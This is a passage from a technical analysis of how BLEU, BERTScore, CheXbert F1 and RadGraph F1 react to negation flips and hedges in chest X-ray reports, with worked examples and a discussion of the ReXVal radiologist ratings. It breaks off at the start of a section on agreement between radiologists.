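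Inserting a hedge has about half the effect of replacing a word. After Edit B, every reference token still has its old counterpart, so recall hardly changes and "possibly" can lower only precision. Under the same assumptions, F1 falls by about (1 − *s*)/(2*L*). Deleting "no" does the reverse, lowering only recall. A replaced negation should therefore lower F1 more than an inserted hedge does, even if the model does not capture the meaning of either.

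### Rescaling and word weights

Raw BERTScores tend to bunch near the top of the scale, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version. They average the scores of random pairs of sentences from the web to get a baseline *b*, then convert each score *F* to (*F* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). One German-to-English translation system they report has a raw F1 of 0.9433 and a rescaled F1 of 0.6642. These values imply a *b* of about 0.83, so rescaling multiplies every difference between scores by roughly six.

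Rescaling would turn the illustrative drop of 0.010 into almost 0.06, which looks much larger, but the control's drop would also grow sixfold and the order of the reports wouldn't change. Rescaling matters mainly when someone compares drops across studies, because rescaled and raw drops are on different scales. The baseline, which comes from random pairs of web sentences, also suits radiology poorly. Two unrelated chest X-ray reports share far more vocabulary than those pairs do, so they will probably still score well above zero after rescaling.

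Zhang and colleagues also describe an optional weighting by inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more influence. The weight of a word is

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\text{share of reference texts that contain } w\right)$$

BERTScore's idf weighting is a poor fit for negation in radiology. If "no" occurred in 95% of the reference reports, its weight would be 0.05, while a word found in 2% of them would have a weight of 3.9. Edit A would then have almost no effect on the score, and Control C, a harmless edit that involves rarer words, could lower the score more than the harmful Edit A. An inserted "possibly" would count for more than "no", but so would any other rare word in its place. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting helped with image captions but made little consistent difference to translation, and they left it out of their main recommendation.

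### Encoders trained on radiology reports

A more promising change is to replace the general language model, or encoder, with one trained on radiology text. Xu and colleagues did this in their software package by training ModernBERT, a general encoder, on findings and impressions from three large chest X-ray collections. They used contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of other texts farther apart.

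In a retrieval test, the encoder ranked reports by their similarity to a given report, and a result counted as correct if the two shared a diagnostic label. On a set with five conditions, 60.3% of the top five results were correct, compared with 39.4% for ModernBERT before the extra training. The new encoder has clearly learned something about radiology, but the test doesn't isolate negation, since an encoder can find reports about effusions largely by their vocabulary. The evidence from radiologists' ratings is mixed. With the new encoder, BERTScore's tau over the pooled candidates became reliably negative, at -0.076, but among candidates for the same reference, ordinary BERTScore was one of the top three metrics and the new version was not.

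Messina, Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting and Encoding*, tested more directly whether medical encoders keep opposite statements apart. For each of 2,412 sentences that radiologists had annotated, they counted how many of the 100 most similar sentences contradicted it. The average was 8.6 with BioClinicalBERT, which was trained on clinical notes, and 12.2 with BioLinkBERT, which was trained on biomedical papers.

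Most neighbours were therefore compatible, as expected if many of them describe the same thing in similar words. Messina and colleagues also had ChatGPT write difficult sets of three sentences, and tested whether each encoder placed the first closer to the second than to the third. BioClinicalBERT was right 60.1% of the time and BioLinkBERT 52.0%, which is barely better than guessing. On ordinary paraphrases of observations, they scored 92.2% and 75.3%. These results show that training on medical text alone does not make an encoder good at fine distinctions. They don't measure how far BERTScore would drop, because the tests compare one vector per sentence and BERTScore compares tokens.

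*Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023) offers some contrary evidence. It uses CXR-BERT, an encoder trained partly on MIMIC-CXR, to compare reports. A reworded sentence scored almost as high as an identical one, while wrong diagnoses and changed locations lowered the score. A good metric should behave this way, but the evidence comes from a handful of examples, and the errors described are not negation flips.

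Models trained on images and reports together also have trouble with negation. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) tested such a model on negated findings, and the model did worse than average on pneumothorax, effusion, consolidation and pneumonia. It did best on fractures and support devices, possibly because radiologists rule out pneumothorax and effusion so often that a mention of either is weak evidence that it is present. If so, the model would be weakest on the findings that testers are most likely to flip.

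Anschütz and colleagues trained a general sentence encoder on pairs labelled as negations or paraphrases. On a benchmark of deliberately damaged translations, its sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, but its sensitivity to replaced names fell from 0.12 to 0.04. It also did worse on text retrieval. Training an encoder to detect negation could therefore make it less useful for other errors.

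Messina and colleagues likewise trained their own encoder on contradictory radiology statements. Their CXRFEScore uses the same greedy matching as BERTScore but compares and averages over whole facts instead of tokens. The running example contains about four facts. If three match perfectly and the flipped one has a best match of 0.2, the score falls from 1 to 0.8. The same mismatch in one of 21 tokens would lower the score by 0.04. Using facts reduces the dilution, but in a report with twenty facts, one false pneumothorax would still count for only a twentieth of the score. The method also depends on the encoder giving the flipped fact a low similarity.

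### The defence that BLEU is meant for averages

A defender of BLEU could object to judging it by a single report, because Papineni and colleagues designed it to compare translation systems over a whole test collection. They pool the n-gram counts from all the texts before calculating the precisions. They wanted to give developers a quick way to separate good ideas from bad ones. Across five systems, two of them human translators and three of them programs, BLEU's correlation with the ratings of English-speaking judges was 0.99.

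Later evidence supports using BLEU for that purpose, but only in translation. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers. Most of the correlations for whole translation systems were at least 0.70. Correlations were poor for individual texts, and for other kinds of generated text they were poor even for whole systems. Reiter concludes that the evidence doesn't support using BLEU outside translation or to judge individual texts. Radiology reports aren't translations, and Guo and colleagues' training program uses BLEU to judge individual texts, since it rewards each draft by its own score.

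The defence is weaker still for BERTScore, because Zhang and colleagues present it as particularly suitable for analysing specific examples.

Averaging does help with random variation. One correct draft may happen to use the radiologist's wording and another may not, but over thousands of reports these differences even out between two systems with similar styles. In perturbation tests, chance differences between a flip and its control likewise even out over many matched pairs.

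Averaging can't remove a difference that always points the same way. Suppose two systems write 50-word reports that match the reference except for an occasional changed word. The first turns a denied pneumothorax into a present one in 10% of its reports. The second makes no clinical errors but writes "slightly" for "mildly" in 50% of its reports. One changed word lowers BLEU-2 by 0.030 at this length, so the first system loses 0.003 on average and the second loses 0.015. BLEU therefore ranks the dangerous system first, and a larger test collection would make that ranking more certain.

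Consistent differences in style are common in practice. Banerjee and colleagues took 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in a standard style without changing its content. They then scored the same error-containing candidates against both the original and the rewritten references. BLEU-2 and BERTScore both rated the candidates significantly better against the rewritten references, whose style matched theirs, in every country. BERTScore had the most consistent shift of the seven metrics. A clinician checked only ten of the rewrites, so some of the shift may come from altered content, but averaging across countries will not remove a shift that appears in all six.

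A corpus average is worst at revealing rare but serious status errors, because the small drop in one report's score is averaged with all the reports that don't contain the error. If a system reversed one denial in every hundred 50-word reports, its average BLEU-2 would fall by 0.0003. A developer would miss that error in the average score but could find it by counting reversed findings.

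## What a changed finding status does to CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1

CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1 compare findings instead of words, so Edit A should lower both scores and Control C should lower neither. CheXbert F1 can behave this way, but some versions ignore hedges, and one common version leaves out pneumothorax. RadGraph F1 can fall further for Control C than for the false pneumothorax in Edit A.

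### CheXbert's categories and classes

Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained *CheXbert*, a language model that assigns a class to each of 14 categories for a chest X-ray report. Twelve categories are abnormalities: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, edema (fluid in the lungs), enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened heart or central chest), fracture, lung lesion, lung opacity, pleural effusion, pneumonia, pneumothorax, and "pleural other" for remaining problems of the lung's lining. The other two are support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding".

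Each category except No Finding can be positive (present), negative (absent), uncertain or blank (not mentioned). No Finding can only be positive or blank.

CheXbert is a neural network, although Xu and colleagues describe it as rule-based. Smit and colleagues first trained it to reproduce the labels that an older, rule-based program, the CheXpert labeller, gave to about 190,000 reports. The labeller searches for listed phrases and applies rules for negation and uncertainty. Smit and colleagues then trained CheXbert further on reports labelled by radiologists, along with copies machine-translated into German and back.

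A perfect labeller would mark cardiomegaly and pleural effusion as present and pneumothorax as absent in the 21-word reference report. The calculations below assume that it leaves every other finding blank, despite the sentence "The lungs are otherwise clear".

### From four classes to one F1

F1 needs a single positive class, which is usually presence. Write TP for the number of categories present in both reports, FP for those present only in the candidate, and FN for those present only in the reference. Then

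$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

After Edit A, cardiomegaly and effusion are present in both reports and pneumothorax is present only in the candidate, so the score is 4/5, or 0.80. Control C changes no label and scores 1.00. The extra drop due to harm is therefore 0.20, compared with zero for BLEU.

Edit B makes the effusion uncertain, so its score depends on how the program counts uncertain findings. If they count as present, the score stays at 1.00. If they don't, the candidate is missing one of two findings and scores 2/3, or 0.67.

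| Change to the reference report | F1 on presence, uncertain counts as present | F1 on presence, uncertain does not count | F1 on absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A: "no" becomes "a" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Edit B: "possibly" inserted | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Control C: "mildly" becomes "slightly" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "There is no pneumothorax." deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "There is no pneumothorax" becomes "Pneumothorax cannot be excluded" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
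| "a small left pleural effusion" becomes "no left pleural effusion" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each convention for handling the "uncertain" label misses one kind of hedge. If "uncertain" counts as present, a doubtful effusion scores the same as a definite one, and a pneumothorax that "cannot be excluded" scores the same as one the radiologist saw. If it does not count as present, the doubtful effusion scores the same as a denied one, and changing "no pneumothorax" to "pneumothorax cannot be excluded" does not affect the score.

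The way uncertain labels are counted affects some findings far more than others. In the reports that Smit and colleagues used for training, the older labeller marked pneumonia as present in 4,647 and uncertain in 15,907. Counting uncertain as present multiplies the number of pneumonia cases by more than four. For pneumothorax, the counts were 17,688 and 2,704, so it adds only 15%. A test of hedges on pneumonia could give opposite results under the two conventions, and many published scores don't come with enough information to tell which was used. *Libra* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a report generator, lists "uncertain" among the labels behind its score but gives no rule for counting it. Xu and colleagues describe an F1 over presence and absence but don't explain how they count uncertain labels.

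The score's name doesn't reliably show which labeller was used, either. *Libra* calls its score CheXpert F1, after the list of categories, although CheXbert produces the labels. Guo and colleagues used the same name for a score based on the older CheXpert labeller.

### How the drop depends on the number of findings

CheXbert F1 changes with the number of findings present, but not with report length if the labels stay the same. If the reference has *k* findings and the candidate otherwise matches, one false finding lowers the score by 1/(2*k* + 1), and one missing finding lowers it by 1/(2*k* − 1). With two findings, as in the running example, the drops are 0.20 and 0.33. With five, they are 0.09 and 0.11. A false pneumothorax therefore lowers the score less when the patient has more findings, even though the error is no less dangerous.

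In a normal report, the drop in CheXbert F1 depends on whether the score includes the No Finding label. If it does, No Finding is the only label present in the reference. A false pneumothorax replaces that label with another, so F1 falls from 1 to 0. If the score excludes No Finding, comparing the normal report with itself gives 0/0, and the program has to substitute a value. Testers who change negated findings to positive ones in normal reports need to know that value, because they measure every drop from it.

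### Averages over five or fourteen categories

Developers usually calculate the score over a whole test set. A micro average pools the counts for all categories and calculates one F1 from them. A macro average is the mean of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both averages for seven generators. The paper's own system scored 0.603 on the micro average over 14 categories and 0.437 on the macro average. This gap of 0.166 is twice the range of the seven systems' micro averages.

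Developers also report both averages over five common categories, usually atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. Pneumothorax isn't among them, so Edit A scores 1.00 on the five-category version even with perfect labels.

Reversed denials lower average CheXbert F1 more than average BLEU, but the drop is still small. Suppose a test set has 1,000 reports with 1,350 findings present, including 30 cases of pneumothorax. A system reverses ten denials of pneumothorax and makes no other errors. Its F1 for pneumothorax falls from 1 to 60/70, or 0.857, which a developer would notice. The macro average over 14 categories falls by only 0.010 and the micro average by 0.004. At the same rate of one reversed denial per hundred reports, average BLEU-2 fell by 0.0003 in 50-word reports. The score for each category is therefore much more useful than either F1 average for finding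 reversed denials.

### F1 on negative mentions

An F1 on presence treats a finding reported as absent the same as one that isn't mentioned, so deleting "There is no pneumothorax" doesn't change the score. Nguyen and colleagues introduced Negative F1, which uses explicit absence as the positive class. They also calculate it over the five conditions that radiologists in their data most often reported as absent, excluding cardiomegaly because the test set had too few examples. The five are pneumothorax, pneumonia, edema, pleural effusion and consolidation, so this score does cover Edit A.

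The last column of the table above shows that the running example's F1 on absence is 0 both after Edit A and after the deletion of the denial, because neither candidate denies a pneumothorax. The F1 on presence is 0.80 after Edit A and 1.00 after the deletion. A tester therefore needs both scores to tell a reversed denial from a missing one.

Negative F1 also penalises harmless differences in which absent findings a report mentions. If a draft correctly writes "no pneumothorax" and the radiologist didn't mention it, that counts as a false positive. Radiologists leave most absent findings unmentioned, so even a clinically accurate generator can score badly. Among the six systems that Nguyen and colleagues compared, the highest Negative F1 was 0.077 and the highest F1 on presence was 0.307. The system with the highest Negative F1 retrieves sentences that rule out the conditions named in the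 indication. The low scores are probably due more to differences in which absent findings are mentioned than to reversed findings. This is less of a problem in a perturbation test, because the candidate starts with the same negative statements as the reference.

### CheXbert vector similarity

Some studies compare reports using CheXbert's embeddings instead of its labels. CheXbert vector similarity is the cosine similarity between the two reports' embeddings. It is a different score from CheXbert F1, so the values in the table don't apply to it. It is also a component of RadCliQ, a composite score.

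The cosine similarity between CheXbert's report vectors requires no rule for uncertain labels and can change when no label does. CheXbert makes all 14 classification decisions from a single vector for the whole report. That vector must carry some information about whether a pneumothorax is present, or the model could not label it correctly. But cosine similarity compares the whole vector, so a flip that changes one label may leave the two vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. The size of the drop in similarity can't be worked out by hand, so it has to be measured.

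### Differences that the labels do not record

Many serious findings, such as free air in the abdomen, are outside CheXbert's 14 categories, so changing "no free air" to "free air" may not change any abnormality label. Smit and colleagues point out that No Finding offers a partial safeguard. If CheXbert leaves No Finding blank along with the other 13 categories, the report may describe something outside the list. But No Finding is one of the categories that CheXbert labels least accurately.

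A longer list of labels may help. Xu and colleagues also compared SRR-BERT, a labeller with 55 labels, with radiologists' error counts. Its tau over the pooled candidates was -0.133, which is in the right direction, unlike CheXbert's. For omitted findings within the same reference, its tau was -0.512, almost equal to CheXbert's. The two labellers also differ in other ways, so these results don't show that the extra labels caused the improvement.

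The labels also leave out side, size and severity. Control C does not change CheXbert F1 because "mildly" and "slightly" produce the same label, but changing "mildly" to "severely" would not change it either.

Degrees of doubt disappear in a similar way. "Likely pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" are both uncertain, so swapping them doesn't change the score under either convention. Smit and colleagues' examples show how broad the uncertain class is. It includes opacities that "could well reflect" consolidation, a fairly strong suspicion, and consolidation that "cannot be entirely excluded", a weak one. It even includes an unchanged heart outline, because a reader who doesn't know the earlier size can't tell whether the heart is enlarged, though the radiologist may have had no doubt.

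Changes in certainty occur in generated text. Huang and colleagues built a system that writes out its reasoning before the report, then used a language model to compare 597 claims in the final reports with that reasoning. Seven claims differed from it in certainty and two contradicted it. These counts measure consistency within one system, so they don't show how often its certainty was wrong, but they suggest that a shift in certainty can be more common than an outright reversal.

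The conventions also matter in training, since Huang and colleagues use agreement on CheXbert labels as a reward. If such a reward counts uncertain as present, a generator gets no extra reward for learning when to write "possible".

### Errors by the labeller

The calculations so far assume perfect labels. Smit and colleagues checked CheXbert's labels against a radiologist's. For each category, they calculated separate F1 scores for positive, negative and uncertain labels, then averaged the three, weighted by how often each class occurred. This F1 measures the labeller and is separate from the CheXbert F1 used to score reports. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert averaged 0.798 and a second radiologist 0.805, so some of CheXbert's shortfall from 1 reflects disagreement between radiologists.

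CheXbert's accuracy varied by category, with scores of 0.928 for pneumothorax, 0.919 for pleural effusion and 0.835 for pneumonia, but only 0.664 for lung lesion and 0.640 for No Finding. Edits that flip a pneumothorax or effusion finding are therefore among those it is most likely to detect. The published figures combine the three classes, so they don't give its accuracy on negation alone.

The choice of labeller matters most for negation and hedging. On the MIMIC-CXR test set, CheXbert assigned a net 131 more correct labels than the older CheXpert labeller, including 45 negative and 46 uncertain labels. In one example from Smit and colleagues, the older labeller marked the fracture in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as present. If a tester then deleted "no evidence of", the fracture label would stay positive, so the false fracture would not lower a score based on these labels.

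A harmless edit can also change a labeller's output. Smit and colleagues explain that the older program left cardiomegaly blank in a report that read "Heart is mildly enlarged" because it looks for "the heart" or "heart size" but not for "heart" alone. CheXbert labelled that report correctly. Deleting the first "The" from the running example would probably cause the same error in the older program, which would lower the score to 0.67, below the 0.80 for a false pneumothorax.

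Nguyen and colleagues found a related problem when they used a language model to remove references to earlier images and other material from reports. Although the rewriting was meant to preserve the findings, CheXbert's labels before and after it agreed with an F1 of only 0.855 for positive mentions and 0.821 for negative ones on 160 test sentences. The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to flaws in the language model and partly to flaws in CheXbert.

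Edited reports may also be harder to label than real ones. The older labeller marked 70% of the pneumothorax mentions in its reports as negative. A model trained on those labels could learn to associate the word "pneumothorax" with absence and give too little weight to a missing "no". A tester can check whether CheXbert does this by reading its labels for the edited reports.

### RadGraph's entities and relations

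Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) designed RadGraph to cover most of the clinically relevant content in the findings and impression, rather than a fixed list of diseases. Its extraction model, or parser, marks short stretches of text as entities and links them with relations.

Each entity has one of four labels. *Toward expanding the scope of radiology report summarization to multiple anatomies* (2022) gives the codes that identify them:

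- anatomy, such as "heart" (ANAT-DP);
- an observation that is definitely present (OBS-DP);
- an observation that is uncertain (OBS-U);
- an observation that is definitely absent (OBS-DA).

An observation can be a disease, a visual feature or a descriptive word such as "small". Words like "no" and "possibly" are not observations, and they affect the graph through the labels of the words around them.

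RadGraph has three relations. "Located at" links an observation to a body part, "modify" links a describing word to the word it describes, and "suggestive of" links one observation to another that a radiologist infers from it.

An ideal parse of the running example has ten entities and six relations:

| Sentence | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| The heart is mildly enlarged. | heart (anatomy); mildly, enlarged (present) | mildly modifies enlarged; enlarged is located at heart |
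| There is no pneumothorax. | pneumothorax (absent) | None |
| There is a small left pleural effusion. | left, pleural (anatomy); small, effusion (present) | small modifies effusion; left modifies pleural; effusion is located at pleural |
| The lungs are otherwise clear. | lungs (anatomy); clear (present) | clear is located at lungs |

### Whether a match requires the same status

Several scores share the name RadGraph F1. One averages an F1 for entities and an F1 for relations. It is hard to tell from published descriptions whether this version compares status. Xu and colleagues attribute it to Jain and colleagues and write that it did not consider whether entities matched by text, type or shared relations. That can't be true of all three, because the program has to compare something. The F1 in the RadGraph paper measures the parser against radiologists. It counts an entity as correct only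 if its boundaries and type are both right, and the type includes the status. It counts a relation as correct only if its type and both of its entities are right.

Applied to a pair of reports, that rule would require both the words and the status label to match. A looser program might compare only the words, so "pneumothorax" would match even if one report described it as present and the other as absent. A tester can check a given program by scoring "There is a pneumothorax" against "There is no pneumothorax". If the parser labels both correctly and the score is still 1, the program does not compare status labels.

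Zhang and colleagues describe another version, which *Libra* calls RG_ER, as matching entities on their text, their type and whether they have at least one relation. The type includes the status, so two entities match only if they have the same status.

The variants of RadGraph F1 give different values for the same reports. On a scale of 0 to 100, *Libra*'s reports scored 32.4 on the averaged version and 36.9 on RG_ER. Xu and colleagues calculated three graph scores that treat relations differently, and one system's findings sections scored 26.8, 24.2 and 17.4 on them.

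### The running example in RadGraph F1

Edit A changes only the label of "pneumothorax", from absent to present. If entities must have the same status to match, nine of the ten match and the entity F1 is 0.90. Pneumothorax has no relations in this report, so all six relations still match and the relation F1 is 1.00. The average of the two scores is 0.95.

Control C replaces the entity "mildly" with "slightly". The entity F1 is again 0.90, but the change also breaks the relation between "mildly" and "enlarged", so the relation F1 is 5/6, or 0.83. The average is 0.87, so a harmless synonym lowers the score more than twice as much as a false pneumothorax does.

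| Change to the reference report | Entity F1 | Relation F1 | Average | Average if status is ignored | RG_ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A: "no" becomes "a" | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Edit B: "possibly" inserted | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Control C: "mildly" becomes "slightly" | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| "also" inserted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
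| "There is no pneumothorax." deleted | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| "There is no" shortened to "No" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

RadGraph F1 does improve on BLEU in some rows. Shortening "There is no" to "No" lowered BLEU-2 to 0.875 but does not lower RadGraph F1, because the removed words are not entities. Inserting "possibly" lowers the average by 0.27 and inserting "also" does not change it, while BLEU scored the two insertions equally.

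RadGraph F1 drops more than five times as much for Edit B as for Edit A, although a false pneumothorax is probably the more serious error. The difference comes from the wording around each finding. "Small" describes the effusion and is itself an observation, so an ideal parse marks both words as uncertain. Under the strict rule, the two relations involving those words also stop matching. "Pneumothorax" has no modifiers or relations, so only one word is affected. A status change therefore lowers RadGraph F1 more when the report describes the finding in more detail, and radiologists seldom add detail to a finding that they are ruling out.

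The running example is also much shorter than most reports. The 500 reports in Jain and colleagues' released development set average about 29 entities and 22 relations. In a report that size, flipping a lone entity lowers the averaged score by 0.017, and replacing a describing word that has one relation lowers it by 0.040. These reports average 62 words in the findings and impression, and changing one word in a text that long lowers BLEU-2 by about 0.024. The same negation flip can therefore cause a smaller raw drop in RadGraph F1 than in BLEU-2.

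With RG_ER, Edit A and Control C both score 0.90, so the extra drop due to harm is zero. On the averaged version it is -0.08. If the control instead deleted "The" before "lungs", its score would not drop, and the extra drop due to harm would be 0.05 on the averaged version and 0.10 on RG_ER. The sign of the extra drop depends on whether the control changes a word that RadGraph treats as an entity. A fair test needs both kinds of control, with separate results for each, because real drafts differ from references in both descriptive words and small grammatical ones.

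### Errors by the parser

RadGraph's parser handles negation much better than hedging. Jain and colleagues measured how well its entity labels agreed with radiologists' on 50 MIMIC-CXR reports and 50 reports from CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital collection. They also compared two radiologists' labels with each other.

| Entity label | Parser, MIMIC-CXR | Radiologists, MIMIC-CXR | Parser, CheXpert | Radiologists, CheXpert |
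|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.941 | 0.944 |
| Observation, present | 0.922 | 0.981 | 0.884 | 0.917 |
| Observation, uncertain | 0.700 | 0.953 | 0.714 | 0.757 |
| Observation, absent | 0.952 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.960 |

The parser had fewer uncertain entities to learn from than absent ones, 4.7% versus 11.2% of the entities in its training reports. The test sets also contained few uncertain entities, 43 from MIMIC-CXR and about 55 from CheXpert, so the F1 values for uncertainty are rough.

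On the CheXpert reports, the radiologists agreed with each other on uncertain entities with an F1 of only 0.757, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as uncertain. One radiologist labelled the osteopenia (low bone density) in "with suggestion of osteopenia" as present, while the parser labelled it as uncertain. On MIMIC-CXR the radiologists agreed well, so most of the shortfall there comes from parser errors.

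These errors should affect Edit B more than Edit A. After Edit A, the parser will usually recognise the new status, so the drop should be close to the calculated one. After Edit B, it may still mark "effusion" as present, which leaves the score at 1.00, the same as for "also". It may also mark "effusion" as uncertain but leave "small" as present, which gives an average of 0.78 instead of 0.73. If the parser missed the hedge completely in 30% of reports and parsed the rest correctly, the mean drop for Edit B would shrink from 0.27 to 0.19. Testing more reports would not correct this, because a missed hedge always makes the drop smaller.

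The parser also makes errors on relations, with an F1 of 0.82 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.73 on CheXpert. Radiologists themselves disagree about how words connect. For "bands of coarse linear opacity", one linked "bands", "coarse" and "linear" to "opacity", and another linked each word to the next in a chain. If a harmless edit makes the parser switch between such readings, relations that don't involve the edited word can change too.

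Unlike BERTScore's embeddings, the labels and graphs are easy to read, so a tester can see why a score fell only slightly or not at all. If the label for "pneumothorax" is still OBS-DA after Edit A, the parser missed the flip. If the label has changed to OBS-DP and the score is still 1.00, the matching rule ignores status. If the score has fallen by only 0.02 in a long report, both the parser and the rule may have worked correctly, because the one changed label is a small share of the graph.

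## Radiologists' error counts as the measure of severity

The false pneumothorax in Edit A lowers RadGraph F1 by 0.05, and only a clinician can judge whether that drop is too small. Studies usually take this judgment from ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports. The counts measure fairly well how much is wrong with a whole report. They are less useful for a single negation or hedge, because they don't show which words a radiologist objected to or how serious each error was.

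### The design of ReXVal

Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, picked 50 chest X-ray studies at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set. For each study, they searched the training set for the report that scored highest against the reference on each of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert vector similarity and RadGraph F1. The four candidates were therefore real reports about other patients. The researchers used only the impression section of each report.

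In one study, the reference report describes low lung volumes on both sides, crowded vessel markings and atelectasis at both lung bases. BERTScore's top match mentions the atelectasis but not the crowded markings, and RadGraph F1's top match mentions neither. All three texts open with "No acute cardiopulmonary process", so these candidates can't show whether either score would detect a missing "no".

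Each radiologist saw the reference at the top of the page and the four candidates below it in random order, without knowing which score had picked which. All six were co-investigators on the project. For every candidate, they entered the number of clinically significant and clinically insignificant errors in each of six categories:

- a false finding;
- an omitted finding;
- a wrong location;
- a wrong severity;
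- a comparison with an earlier image that the reference doesn't make;
- an omitted comparison that describes a change since an earlier image.

The standard was the reference report, so a candidate that correctly described something the reference had missed would still collect an error.

Yu and colleagues chose high-scoring candidates so that radiologists could pick out distinct errors, which is hard when two reports have almost nothing in common. They acknowledge that this left ReXVal with few poor reports. Across the whole test set, the reports retrieved by BLEU averaged 0.566 on BLEU-2, while the best of five report generators from that period averaged 0.087. Results from ReXVal may therefore not hold for drafts that differ much more from the reference.

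Retrieval also reveals errors that a score penalises too little, because the report that scores closest to the reference may still contain serious errors. BLEU's top matches averaged 0.607 clinically significant false findings, compared with 0.363 for BERTScore's and 0.300 for RadGraph F1's. CheXbert's top matches averaged 0.193 significant errors of location, compared with 0.087 for BLEU's, which is expected because CheXbert's labels leave out side and position.

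BLEU's excess of false findings is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which BLEU did not distinguish Edit A from a harmless synonym. It does not confirm that result, because a false finding in a retrieved report can be a whole extra sentence about another patient's disease. The statistical tests for these comparisons treated the six radiologists' ratings of each candidate as six independent observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

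### Where a negation flip or a hedge would count

ReXVal contains no controlled edits, but its categories can be applied to the running example.

| Change to the reference report | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Edit A: "no pneumothorax" becomes "a pneumothorax" | False finding |
| "a small left pleural effusion" becomes "no left pleural effusion" | Omitted finding |
| "There is a small left pleural effusion." deleted | Omitted finding |
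| "There is no pneumothorax." deleted | Probably none |
| "small" becomes "large" | Wrong severity |
| Edit B: "possibly" inserted | No clear category |

A negation flip counts as a false finding if it reports an absent finding as present, and as an omission if it reports a present finding as absent. A candidate report that doesn't mention a present finding also gets one omission. But when there is a left pleural effusion, a doctor who reads "no left pleural effusion" is misinformed, whereas a doctor who reads nothing about an effusion may still wonder about it and look at the image.

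Edit B is harder to classify. "Wrong severity" refers to how severe a finding is, and "possibly" changes only the stated certainty. One radiologist might still count the edit as wrong severity, another might call it an omission because the candidate no longer states the effusion as definite, and a third might not count it at all. The average count would then contain fractions of an error in several categories. Li and colleagues list uncertainty among the clinically relevant matters that the six categories don't capture adequately, along with size, distance and contradictions within a report.

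Radiologists label each error as either clinically significant or not. Suppose one candidate reports a pneumothorax that the reference report denies, while another puts a small effusion on the wrong side and omits a nodule that needs follow-up. If the radiologists consider all three errors significant, the candidate with two errors ranks as worse, although the false pneumothorax may be more dangerous in the short term. A metric that ranked the false pneumothorax as worse would get a lower tau.

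The counts also aren't linked to particular words. An average of 0.5 false findings can mean that three of the six radiologists counted one error each, or that one radiologist counted three. The released file lists each radiologist's counts, so a researcher can tell these cases apart but can't tell which phrases the radiologists counted as errors. When a candidate clearly has only one error of a given kind, the share of radiologists who called it significant could serve as a rough grade of severity. Li and colleagues point out that the dataset doesn't record the radiologists' reasons either, so researchers can't use it to learn why an error was judged significant in one report and insignificant in another.

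### Correlations for the four scores

Yu and colleagues first calculated Kendall's tau between each score and the average number of errors the six radiologists counted. Their tau is positive when higher scores go with fewer errors. The values below follow that convention, so those from Xu and colleagues, who use the opposite one, have their signs reversed.

| Score | Tau, all errors | Tau, significant errors |
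|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.459 | 0.445 |
| CheXbert vector similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 |

The four metrics have surprisingly similar correlations with radiologists' error counts, given how differently they work. BLEU did almost as well as RadGraph F1. Counting only clinically significant errors lowered all four correlations slightly, so there is no sign that any of the metrics responds more to serious errors than to trivial ones.

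The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The one for BERTScore runs from 0.497 to 0.503, but with 200 independent pairs, the standard error of tau is about 0.05 when there is no true correlation, and it would not be many times smaller at a tau of 0.5. The pairs also aren't fully independent, because four candidates share each reference. The intervals were calculated from 1,000 random resamples of the data. The average of 1,000 such resamples would have an interval of about ±0.003, which matches the reported width, so the published intervals probably describe the precision of that average. A realistic interval would be closer to ±0.1, which would make differences of 0.04 between scores too small to establish a ranking.

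This helps to explain why papers differ on which score is best. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a review, reports that RadGraph F1 is the single score that correlates most strongly with radiologists' judgment, whereas the first analysis ranked BERTScore higher. The analysis also seems to have changed, since the review lists four components for RadCliQ, the composite score built on these ratings, and the first analysis used only BLEU and RadGraph F1.

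The first analysis describes CheXbert vector similarity as a comparison of the 14 labels, while the data page describes it as a comparison of embeddings. Neither comparison is CheXbert F1, so the ReXVal correlation for "CheXbert" doesn't apply directly to that score. For RadGraph F1, *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, another review, states that two entities match only if both their text and their label agree, while other accounts leave the role of status open. Under this strict rule, Edit A scores 0.95 instead of 1.00.

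### Agreement among the six radiologists

A score can't be expected to follow the radiologists' counts closely if the radiologists disagree with each other. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two radiologists' counts rise and fall together exactly. They averaged it over all pairs of radiologists, separately for the 50 candidates retrieved with each score. The table gives the mean of the four averages for each category.

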